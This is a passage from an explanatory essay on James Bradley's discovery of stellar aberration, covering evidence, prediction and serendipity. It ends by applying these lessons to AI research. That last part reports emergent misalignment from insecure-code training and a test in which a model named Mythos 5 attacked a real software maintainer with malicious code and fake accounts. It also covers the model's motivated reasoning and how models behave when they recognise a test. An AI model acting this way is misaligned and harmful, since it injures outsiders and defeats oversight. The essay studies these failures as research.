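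Now suppose that both readers accept that light takes time, and that Bradley reports a shift that matches the Earth's velocity. If the Earth moves, they give this a 90 per cent chance, leaving 10 per cent for mistakes. If the Earth stands still, the match could be a coincidence, and they estimate its chance as follows:

1. The stars show some noticeable yearly shift: 1 in 10.
2. It reaches its extremes in the right months: 1 in 12.
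3. Its size agrees with the eclipses of Jupiter's moons: 1 in 10.
4. It varies from star to star in the right pattern: 1 in 10.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 12,000. This treats the four as separate coincidences, but a single unknown cause might produce them all. Stanford's argument is a reason to allow for that, so the readers add a chance of 1 in 1,000, which brings the total to about 0.00108. The table follows the undecided reader.

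| Evidence | Chance if the Earth moves | Chance if it stands still | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 to 1 |
| No visible parallax | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Shift matching the Earth's velocity | 0.9 | 0.00108 | About 750 to 1 |

Aberration raises this reader's belief in a moving Earth to 99.9 per cent. The belief of the reader who shared Tycho's view of distant stars rises from 9 per cent to almost 99. The two disagreed sharply about the missing parallax, but they nearly agree after learning of aberration.

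Most of the remaining doubt comes from the allowance for an unknown cause, which is twelve times the chance of coincidence. If the undecided reader raises that allowance to 1 in 100, the odds are still about 80 to 1. Only a reader who gives a moving Earth no chance is unaffected, because zero times any number is zero. Anfossi, the censor who dismissed aberration in 1820, seems to have been close to that position.

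### Does evidence count for more if nobody was looking for it?

This calculation doesn't depend on when Bradley saw the shift or what he was looking for. Some philosophers think this is correct, and that only the relation between a theory and the data matters. Others hold that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone designed the theory to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* calls this view predictivism. According to *State of the field*, predictivists now largely agree that data a theorist set out to explain still give the theory some support.

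The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that prediction in itself adds nothing to a theory's credibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view was that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that reason makes the theory more credible. Bradley proposed his explanation after seeing the data, but it also had this kind of support, because astronomers already had good reasons to believe that the Earth moves and that light takes time to travel. He only had to combine the two ideas.

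Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "new" evidence. Mayo (2014) separates three:

- **Nobody knew it before.** The motion of Gamma Draconis fails this test, because Bradley had known about it for well over a year when he found the explanation.
- **No existing theory predicted it.** The motion passes easily, since parallax required the star to move the other way in December.
- **Nobody used it to build the theory.** Some of Bradley's data pass and some do not.

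An unsought effect is new mainly in the sense that no existing theory predicted it. The motion of Gamma Draconis was therefore a good reason to look for a new explanation, but not a reason to prefer one new explanation over another, since a distorted atmosphere would have been just as surprising as aberration.

Worrall defends the third meaning and asks why the order in which theory and evidence appear should matter. Astronomers had known about the oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it in 1915, yet Worrall thinks it supports general relativity at least as strongly as any later prediction does. He contrasts this with a creationist theory that fits the fossil record. He argues that the theory is defective because creationists had to use the fossils to construct it. Mayo calls the corresponding rule "no double-counting": data used to construct a hypothesis should not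 also count as support for it.

### What Bradley used and what he did not

By this standard, Bradley's evidence falls into several groups.

| Evidence | Part in forming the explanation |
|---|---|
| Dates when Gamma Draconis was furthest north and south | Probably helped to suggest the cause |
| Its 39″ range | Set the width of the full circle, 40.4″ |
| Ranges of the seven other stars | Known beforehand, but not needed to set the width |
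| Travel time of sunlight from Jupiter's moons | Came from other astronomers' work |
| Manfredi's east–west timings | Not available to Bradley |

One star is enough to set the width of the circle, the only adjustable quantity, which leaves seven others as tests. Beta Draconis is a weaker test because it is close to Gamma Draconis in the sky, and almost any cause would move neighbouring stars alike. Eta Ursae Majoris is a better one because the explanation gave its range correctly, while Bradley's earlier sine rule had not. If he had designed the explanation to fit that rule, it would have given the wrong range for this star.

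A strict follower of Worrall might object that Bradley already had all eight ranges when he was looking for a cause, so he could have used the data by rejecting one idea after another until he found one that fitted. His letter does not give enough detail to rule this out. But trying many ideas makes a good fit easier to find only if the ideas can be adjusted to suit the data, and the one he settled on could not be adjusted once he had set the circle's width.

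Bradley's search for something else is part of the history of the discovery. In an essay in the same anthology as Laudan and Leplin's, Wesley Salmon warns against confusing where an idea came from with the evidence for it, which logicians call the genetic fallacy. By that reasoning, the shift would have supported the Earth's motion just as well if Bradley had set out to find it.

An observer's expectations can still affect how far others should trust the observations. Hooke hoped to see parallax and reported a shift that was mostly error. Bradley and Molyneux also expected parallax, so their expectations cannot explain why they recorded a motion in the opposite direction. Bradley made most of his measurements before he thought of aberration, so he could not have biased those towards it.

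Collecting data before forming a theory keeps the theorist's hopes from influencing the data, and making a prediction before seeing the data prevents the theorist from adjusting the theory to fit. Manfredi's timings had both advantages, because he made nearly all of them before he could read Bradley's rule, and Bradley worked out his explanation without seeing them.

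## Was the discovery luck?

According to *Aberration*, an article in an early edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the discovery "was made by accident in the year 1725". That is a fair description of how Bradley and Molyneux found the shift in Gamma Draconis, since they were looking for parallax. But Bradley did not explain the shift until 1728, after an extra observation, almost three years of work with a very good telescope, and a new idea. Some of these depended on chance much more than others.

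### The extra observation

Chance helped bring Bradley to Kew. His uncle, James Pound, had planned the experiment with Molyneux and Graham, and Bradley took his place after Pound died suddenly in November 1724.

The observation of 17 December 1725 was also partly luck, because Bradley made it out of curiosity in a week when he expected no change. He would probably have found the shift soon anyway. From about 10 January to 10 May, Gamma Draconis was roughly 10″ or more south of its place at the solstice, and Molyneux could set the telescope to half an arcsecond, so almost any reading in those four months would have revealed the shift.

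An astronomer who used the quickest test for parallax, one good reading at each solstice, would have missed aberration. They would have found no difference between the readings and correctly concluded that the parallax was too small to see.

The observers benefited in one way from noticing the shift in December rather than March. If they had first noticed it in March, they would have had no winter measurements of their faint control star, 35 Camelopardalis, to compare with the autumn ones, and their test of nutation might have continued well into 1727.

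### The telescope and the years of work

Luck had little to do with the telescope's quality. Molyneux had ordered it to improve on Hooke's, and Whewell thought that nobody could have discovered aberration without better instruments and better methods of observing. Bradley opened his later letter on nutation by crediting the exactness of modern instruments for helping astronomers of his time find small changes.

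The size of the effect was lucky, though. Molyneux wanted to check a parallax of about 30″, and aberration happened to be about as large. If light were 100 times faster, Gamma Draconis would have moved only 0.4″ during the year, too little for Graham's telescope to detect.

Bradley's own persistence contributed to the discovery, and Fisher (2026), in *A local star*, celebrates him for it as well as for his extraordinary skill. Williams notes that his Oxford professorship also let him work on astronomy full-time, and his uncle's widow gave him somewhere to do it. Molyneux had the same puzzle and the same measurements from Kew, but naval business took up his time and he died before Bradley had a full year of observations from Wanstead.

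### The boat on the Thames

In the best-known story about the discovery, Bradley was sailing on the Thames in the autumn of 1728 when he noticed that the vane at the top of the mast shifted every time the boat changed course. The sailors told him that the wind had not changed, only the boat's direction.

A vane on a moving boat shows the combined direction of the real wind and the breeze created by the boat's motion. If the wind blows from the north at 10 knots and the boat sails east at 3 knots, the vane points about 17° east of north. If the boat sails west at the same speed, the vane points about 17° west of north. In aberration, starlight corresponds to the wind and the Earth to the boat.

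Bradley did not mention a boat in his 1729 letter. He went straight from the explanations he had rejected to "At last I conjectured", and then described the narrow tube. The Britannica article does not mention a boat either, although its author thought the discovery was an accident. The earliest printed version of the boat story that historians usually cite is by the chemist Thomson, in *History of the Royal Society* (1812), 84 years after the supposed trip. Thomson was born in 1773, 11 years after Bradley died, so he cannot have heard it from him. Williams repeats the story but says only that the idea "apparently" came to Bradley while sailing.

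This is weak evidence, but the story's absence from the letter does not refute it, because Bradley left out other things too. He also lectured at Oxford for more than thirty years, to classes that averaged over fifty students, and he could have told them an anecdote that he would not put in a scientific paper. We cannot know how much such a story changed before Thomson printed it.

Fisher thinks the idea came from Bradley's earlier work on Jupiter's moons. Before his Oxford appointment in 1721, Bradley had used his own observations to correct the tables astronomers used to predict the moons' motions. Whewell describes how astronomers eventually added Rømer's delay to tables of this kind as the "Equation of Light", a correction for the time light takes to arrive. Bradley would therefore have known this delay from his own work, not just from reading about it.

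The timing of the eclipses also depends on almost the same ratio of speeds as aberration. When the Earth is moving away from Jupiter at its fastest, the interval between eclipses of the innermost moon is about 14 seconds longer than the usual 42½ hours. That is one part in 11,000, which equals the speed at which the distance is growing divided by the speed of light. For aberration, the ratio is the Earth's full orbital speed divided by the speed of light, or about one part in 10,000. There is no record that Bradley made this comparison, but the eclipses gave him a familiar case in which the Earth's motion and the speed of light together changed what an observer saw.

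Fisher's account explains more than the boat story does. A vane can suggest how two motions combine, but it would not have helped anyone who thought light arrives instantly. The accounts could both be true, if Bradley learned from Jupiter's moons that light has a finite speed and got the geometry from the vane. In that case the boat trip was a small piece of luck, because sailors saw vanes shift every day and knew why, but had no unexplained star positions to apply the knowledge to.

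### What the others lacked

Several astronomers before Bradley had aberration in their measurements, so seeing the effect cannot have been enough to make the discovery. The table compares some of them with Bradley's partner at Kew and with Manfredi, who finished his book in 1729 without having read Bradley's explanation.

| Observer | What he had | What he lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Picard, 1671 | A seasonal shift in the Pole Star | Evidence that light takes time, which Rømer presented five years later |
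| Flamsteed, 1690s | Years of measurements of the Pole Star | The right dates for parallax, a steady wall and a control star |
| Maraldi, 1704–05 | Changes in the interval between Sirius and Arcturus | A separate measurement of each star, and belief in Rømer's delay |
| Molyneux, 1725–27 | The Kew observations | A full year of measurements of stars all round the sky |
| Manfredi, to early 1729 | Timings that did not fit parallax | A simple rule for the motion, and freedom to say that the Earth moves |

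Maraldi's case shows that good measurements were of limited use without the right assumption about light. He argued against Rømer's explanation in 1707. Bernard de Fontenelle, the secretary of the Academy of Sciences in Paris, also rejected it. According to Whewell, Fontenelle publicly congratulated himself on narrowly escaping the error of believing it.

Rømer is a harder case because he had both halves of the explanation and apparently never put them together. He came to Paris with Picard in 1672, worked out the delay of light there, and later joined the critics of Flamsteed's parallax. But the measurements covered only the Pole Star, and he may have had little reason to trust them. Bradley had rules for many stars, so he knew much more about the kind of cause he needed.

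### An anomaly needs an expectation

The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn studied discoveries of this kind in *Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery* and *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, both published in 1962. He separated discoveries that accepted theory had predicted, such as radio waves, from those it had not, such as oxygen and X-rays. He argued that discoveries in the second group begin when someone notices that nature does not behave as expected. Scientists then look for regularities in the anomaly, and finally adjust their theories until they expect the new effect.

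Aberration fits this pattern closely. Bradley and Molyneux noticed the anomaly in the winter of 1725–26, Bradley worked out its rules at Wanstead in 1727 and 1728, and astronomers later routinely corrected their observations for it. Kuhn also argued that such discoveries have no exact date. The Britannica article dates aberration to 1725, when nobody knew what it was, while most historians date it to 1728 or 1729.

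Kuhn's account also helps explain why a shift of two or three arcseconds caught Bradley's attention. He knew how parallax should move the star at that season, and the shift did not match. Flamsteed, who had the wrong dates for parallax, measured a much larger shift in the Pole Star and took it for parallax. LitCharts' study guide to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* summarises a similar point about X-rays, that others had seen and ignored the glow that surprised Wilhelm Röntgen.

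Despite his skill, Bradley also missed things. One of Kuhn's examples is Uranus, which astronomers recorded as a star at least 17 times before William Herschel noticed it in 1781. Bradley was one of them. He recorded it at Greenwich around 1750 while measuring the positions of many stars, and had no particular reason to check later whether that one had moved.

### What kind of accident was it?

Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, classifies unexpected discoveries by whether the researcher had a particular problem in mind and which problem the discovery solved.

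| Type | Search | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Targeted | Solves a different problem | Doctors investigating soldiers exposed to mustard gas found a treatment for cancer |
| Mertonian | Targeted | Solves the intended problem by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove, and the rubber became stable |
| Bushian | Untargeted | Solves an existing problem | Constantin Fahlberg noticed a sweet taste on his hands and found saccharin |
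| Stephanian | Untargeted | Solves a problem that arises later | Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask that cracked without scattering, which led to safety glass |

The Kew project was a targeted search, but which type of serendipity it was depends on what Molyneux wanted to find out. If he wanted the distance of a star, aberration didn't help, and the discovery was Walpolian. If he wanted evidence that the Earth moves, aberration provided it by an unexpected route, and the discovery was Mertonian. Parallax would have provided both, so the case has features of both types. Yaqub admits that the boundaries between such types are hard to draw in practice.

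He also says these discoveries come about through a departure from theory, an observer's skill or instruments, a mistake, or a network of people. All but the mistake are easy to find at Kew, where Bradley depended on Hooke's plan, Molyneux's house and Graham's workmanship. A mistake is a less plausible explanation. The biologist Max Delbrück recommended "limited sloppiness" because a slightly untidy experiment can let something unexpected happen, but at Kew sloppiness would have hidden the effect, as the tilted wire probably did in the first four observations.

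### Two kinds of work

The survey at Wanstead was different from the test at Kew. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, describes a type of experiment that is not driven by a specific theory. Researchers typically do such experiments when they have no suitable theory, or even lack the concepts to form one. They vary many conditions to find out which ones matter, and look for stable rules before they look for causes. Here, "exploratory study" means this type of experiment.

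Bradley could choose stars that differed in position and brightness, although he could not vary anything about a star itself. He also looked for rules before he looked for a cause.

Bradley had some theory to guide him. He corrected his measurements for precession and already suspected that the stars' apparent motion depended on the Sun's position. But he could not predict from any of his theories how a new star would move, so his work at Wanstead fits Steinle's description well.

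Beauchemin and Staley ask whether exploratory experiments help to justify scientific claims or only to produce them. Bradley's survey did both, since he used its observations to find his rules and then to test his explanation.

Bradley would have had no reason to build the Wanstead telescope if the targeted test at Kew had not first revealed a motion that nobody could explain.

### The accidents nobody remembers

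Bradley's success shows that exploration can lead to discoveries, but not how often it does, or whether targeted tests would have worked better. People remember the accidents that led somewhere. If 500 astronomers each made an extra observation out of curiosity and one of them found a new effect, historians would write about that one and nobody would count the other 499. Cases like this are therefore weak evidence that scientists should spend more time exploring.

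Collecting more famous accidents does not solve this. Yaqub began with 118 examples, most of them from the papers of the sociologist Robert Merton, who had spent decades gathering cases that people called serendipitous. Such a collection can show how these discoveries happen, but it leaves out the searches that found nothing. Many of the stories may also be untrue. Merton wrote notes in the margins reminding himself to check them, but mostly never managed to. Plausible examples were enough for Yaqub's classification, but they are not enough to measure how often accidents matter.

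A better method is to start with the research projects and see what, if anything, came out of them. Sampat and Yaqub treat serendipity as "a hypothesis, not a fact", and test it on medical research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Most of the NIH's institutes focus on particular diseases. This let Sampat compare each institute's diseases with those in the resulting papers, patents and drugs, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship.

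In *Unexpectedness in medical research*, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) compared grants with papers in 1.2 million grant-paper pairs, covering more than 90,000 grants. The NIH labels each grant with categories such as a disease or field of research. The researchers trained a program on these labels, used it to label the papers, and counted a category as unexpected if the paper had it but the grant did not.

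Seventy per cent of the papers had at least one unexpected category, or 58 per cent with similar categories grouped together. But only 13 per cent had no category in common with their grant. Most research produced something close to its target and something beyond it, as Bradley did when he reported both an upper limit on parallax and a new motion.

Aslan and colleagues also compared different kinds of grant. Papers from disease-oriented grants had a slightly smaller share of unexpected categories, which fits the traditional view that basic research produces more surprises. But when the NIH had asked for proposals on a specific topic, the resulting papers were about four percentage points more likely to contain an unexpected category than papers from other grants. So targeted research can still produce unexpected results, as Molyneux's search for parallax did for him and Bradley.

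These figures measure changes of subject, whether or not the change surprised the researcher. A heart disease paper from a diabetes grant would count as unexpected even if the researcher had planned it all along. Aslan and colleagues did not measure how valuable the unexpected results were, but the proportions of unexpected categories hardly changed when they looked only at the most cited papers.

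## What does the episode suggest for exploratory study of AI systems?

Researchers who study AI models often face the problem Bradley and Molyneux had at the end of 1726, when they could describe a motion well but did not know its cause. A language model that gives a dangerous answer may be pursuing a harmful aim, misreading the request, playing a character, or treating the question as an exercise. Collecting a thousand more answers to the same question would not show which explanation is right, because they all fit the same answer, just as more planetary positions could not decide between Tycho's system and Copernicus's. Researchers have to find conditions in which the explanations predict different behaviour.

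In two recent cases, researchers found a behaviour they were not looking for and then tried to explain it. They do not mention Bradley, so the comparison is this report's own.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They had been studying whether a model can describe habits it picks up in training, and had retrained some models to write code with security holes. Unexpectedly, these models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

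According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Betley's group retrained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples. The retrained model gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the group had selected, and about 6 per cent of the time on a wider set the group had fixed in advance.

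Betley and colleagues trained models on two control datasets, and neither produced the effect. The first contained secure code, to test whether any further training on code weakens a model's safety training. The second was designed to test whether insecure code does so whatever the reason for writing it. It used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class.

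The teaching dataset served as a control, like Bradley's control star. If the code alone were the cause, both insecure datasets should have had the same effect, just as a nodding of the Earth's axis should have shifted both stars observed at Kew equally. The effects differed, so the cause had to involve the code's apparent purpose as well as the code itself.

One of the remaining explanations was that a model might learn from the examples to play a malicious character. Researchers at OpenAI found support for this in 2025 when they compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after such training. One feature that had become more active also responded strongly to quotations from villains. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the retrained model made them rarer.

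*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the training as eroding the model's earlier safety training. A model could give the same answers whether it had lost its restraint or gained a bad character, and both could have happened. The OpenAI experiment is good evidence that the feature helps produce the answers, because changing the feature changed them. It is weaker evidence that "playing a character" correctly describes what the feature does.

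### An attack during a hacking test

The second case began on 28 July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems during a routine test. The institute was running the test to measure how well AI models can hack, not to look for misbehaviour.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in ten of them, models had taken a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

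In the worst run, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. After permitted methods failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) says that the attack caused no real-world harm.

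Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", so it might have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. In August, AISI did not know whether it had. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute as unsure when the agent "understood it was taking real world action".

### Replaying the attack with different information

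Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for AISI by restarting the model at the same point with different information. On long tasks, a model replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and changed misleading words such as "personas" to neutral ones. They then added up to 16 further edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real.

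From each version of the summary, they let the model continue its task. A simulator invented the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person. The possible explanations predict different results as the evidence increases:

| Explanation | Says the attack would harm a real person | Continues the attack |
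|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake about who was real | More often | Less often |
| Failure to take in the new information | No change | No change |
| Pursuit of the task despite the evidence | More often | Little change |

With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 edits. The third explanation predicts this pattern.

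The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which AISI found concerning, but the direct prohibition usually worked where evidence about a real person had not. The prohibition may not explain the whole difference, because the new section also repeated that the targets were real and told the model to undo what it had already done.

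AISI also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for saying that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 types of argument that it judged clearly invalid. In one, the model inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, and so that the attack was acceptable. If the model had only been careless, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion.

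As an attack went on, Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that its target was simulated. To check whether it was responding to new evidence, the researchers had another model, Opus 5, assess what Mythos 5 had seen in 25 of the runs. Opus 5 judged that the new information counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, was neutral in six and supported a link in one.

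Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it tended to reach whatever conclusion let it finish its task. They do not claim to know what happened inside the model. The copy that answered the question was not the copy that carried on with the attack, and the question itself may have prompted the model to consider the harm. In many of the runs where models attacked, they never mentioned harm to real people in their written reasoning. The replay is therefore stronger evidence against a simple mistake than it is about whether the model ignored the harm or never considered it.

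### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved much better, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about the reason. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

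In September, Anthropic had published a study of four other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during tests that should have had no internet access. It replayed three of them with altered information. All three involved attacks on real targets, but the models responded differently:

- **Mythos 5** usually continued when the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
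- **Opus 4.7** had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised this.
- **An internal research model** had stopped by itself on realising that its target was real. In most of the replays it carried on, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck.

Someone who read only the original records would have had trouble telling the first two cases apart and would have judged the third model too favorably.

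Anthropic also showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the task history. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the attack. The results were the same, so the difference probably came from the task the model was trying to complete. Hooke's hope of finding parallax may have affected his readings in a similar way.

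The cause of the biased reasoning is unknown. AISI suspects that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but says its evidence is indirect. Anthropic, which can inspect the training, found examples of such reasoning during it, but they did not become more common as training went on. That counts against the simplest form of AISI's idea, although training could have preserved a habit the models already had.

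### What carries over from Bradley's method

Bradley and AISI both benefited from following up an anomaly unrelated to the purpose of their test. An anomaly is most useful if it recurs. A language model can give different responses to the same input, so one strange response may mean little. Bradley and Molyneux established that Gamma Draconis kept moving before they tried to explain why, and AISI's replays showed that the attack was not a chance result.

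Once an effect is regular, researchers learn most from cases where the explanations predict different results. The control star at Kew was such a case, and so were the insecure code written for teaching and the edited summaries. In both AI studies, the researchers kept most of the situation fixed and changed something that should affect the result under only some of the explanations.

Bradley also put off looking for a cause until he had a full year of measurements from Wanstead. Anthropic, by contrast, was quick to offer a cause when it said in July 2026 that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as the models had written in their reasoning. In September it withdrew this explanation and said that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. Anthropic had a good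 reason to publish quickly, since the attacks had affected outside organisations, but it could have reported what the models did and left the cause open.

Researchers should also test a pattern on data they did not use to find it. In Betley's study, the rate of harmful answers fell from about 20 per cent on the selected questions to 6 per cent on questions fixed in advance. The effect was real, but the selection had made it look more common than it was. AISI wrote 100 new scenarios in which a model had a hacking task and could attack an unrelated outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent. The original attack was therefore not peculiar to one scenario or one model. But all the scenarios were hacking exercises, so they show little about how the models behave in other work.

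Modern researchers have a large advantage over Bradley, who could not alter a star. They can restart a model from the same point many times, change a sentence, or change the model itself. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This kind of experiment can identify a cause.

### Where the comparison fails

Bradley's explanation made exact predictions for seven stars, and the eclipses of Jupiter's moons gave him a separate, rough check. By contrast, "motivated reasoning" predicts only that Mythos 5 will often attack despite the evidence, so a rate of 40 or 80 per cent would have fitted just as well as the 60 per cent observed in AISI's scenarios.

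Anthropic and AISI both built simulated hacking tasks to see how often models would act against outsiders. The tasks and the definitions of harmful action differed, and so did the results:

| Model | Anthropic's replication | AISI's 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 80% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | About 30% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | About 30% | 0.3% |

The two sets of results agree that Mythos 5 was the worst of the three. But the figures for Opus 5 differ by a factor of about 30, and no theory of the model's aims predicts how large the difference should be. Bradley's eight stars gave circles that agreed to within about 1″ in 40″. If they had disagreed by a factor of 30, he would have had to abandon his explanation.

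A model may behave better if it recognises that researchers are studying its conduct, whereas Gamma Draconis moved in the same way whether or not anyone was watching. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be being tested in only 2 per cent of AISI's scenarios. Newer Anthropic models did so much more often and also attacked less, and either better values or better recognition of tests would explain the improvement.

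cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic looks for this recognition in a model's internal activity. For Mythos 5.2, it found signs that recognising a test had influenced a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, AI researchers can't correct for the effect of being tested as Bradley corrected for aberration when he looked for parallax.

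AISI wanted to know whether Mythos 5 would attack a person it had reason to think was real, but nobody real was at risk in the simulated replays. A model that called the situation simulated was therefore right, even if its arguments were bad. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay analysis for this reason. That model said in 89 per cent of runs of the 100 scenarios that the responses to its actions were fabricated. Mythos 5 considered this in only 9 per cent of one set of replays, so the problem probably affects its results less.

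Exploration can also produce false patterns, and the risk grows with the number of things a researcher examines. Suppose someone compares 1,000 internal features with a behaviour, and each unrelated feature has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing to match it. About 50 will match by chance. A second, independent test should leave two or three of these, and a third will probably leave none. Bradley searched for rules among just a handful of stars and still found two that were only approximately true.

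This risk is a reason to be careful with exploratory interpretability, the search through a model's internal activity without a fixed idea of what to look for. Its main attraction is that it can suggest causes nobody had thought of, which was what Bradley needed in 1726. It also gives evidence that doesn't depend on a model's statements about itself. But a feature that researchers call "test awareness" may respond to something else that tests have in common. The name is a hypothesis, and researchers can test part of it by predicting how changing the feature will affect the model's behavior on new tasks, then checking the results. Anthropic was suitably cautious about what it found inside Mythos 5, saying only that the internal evidence "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state justified.
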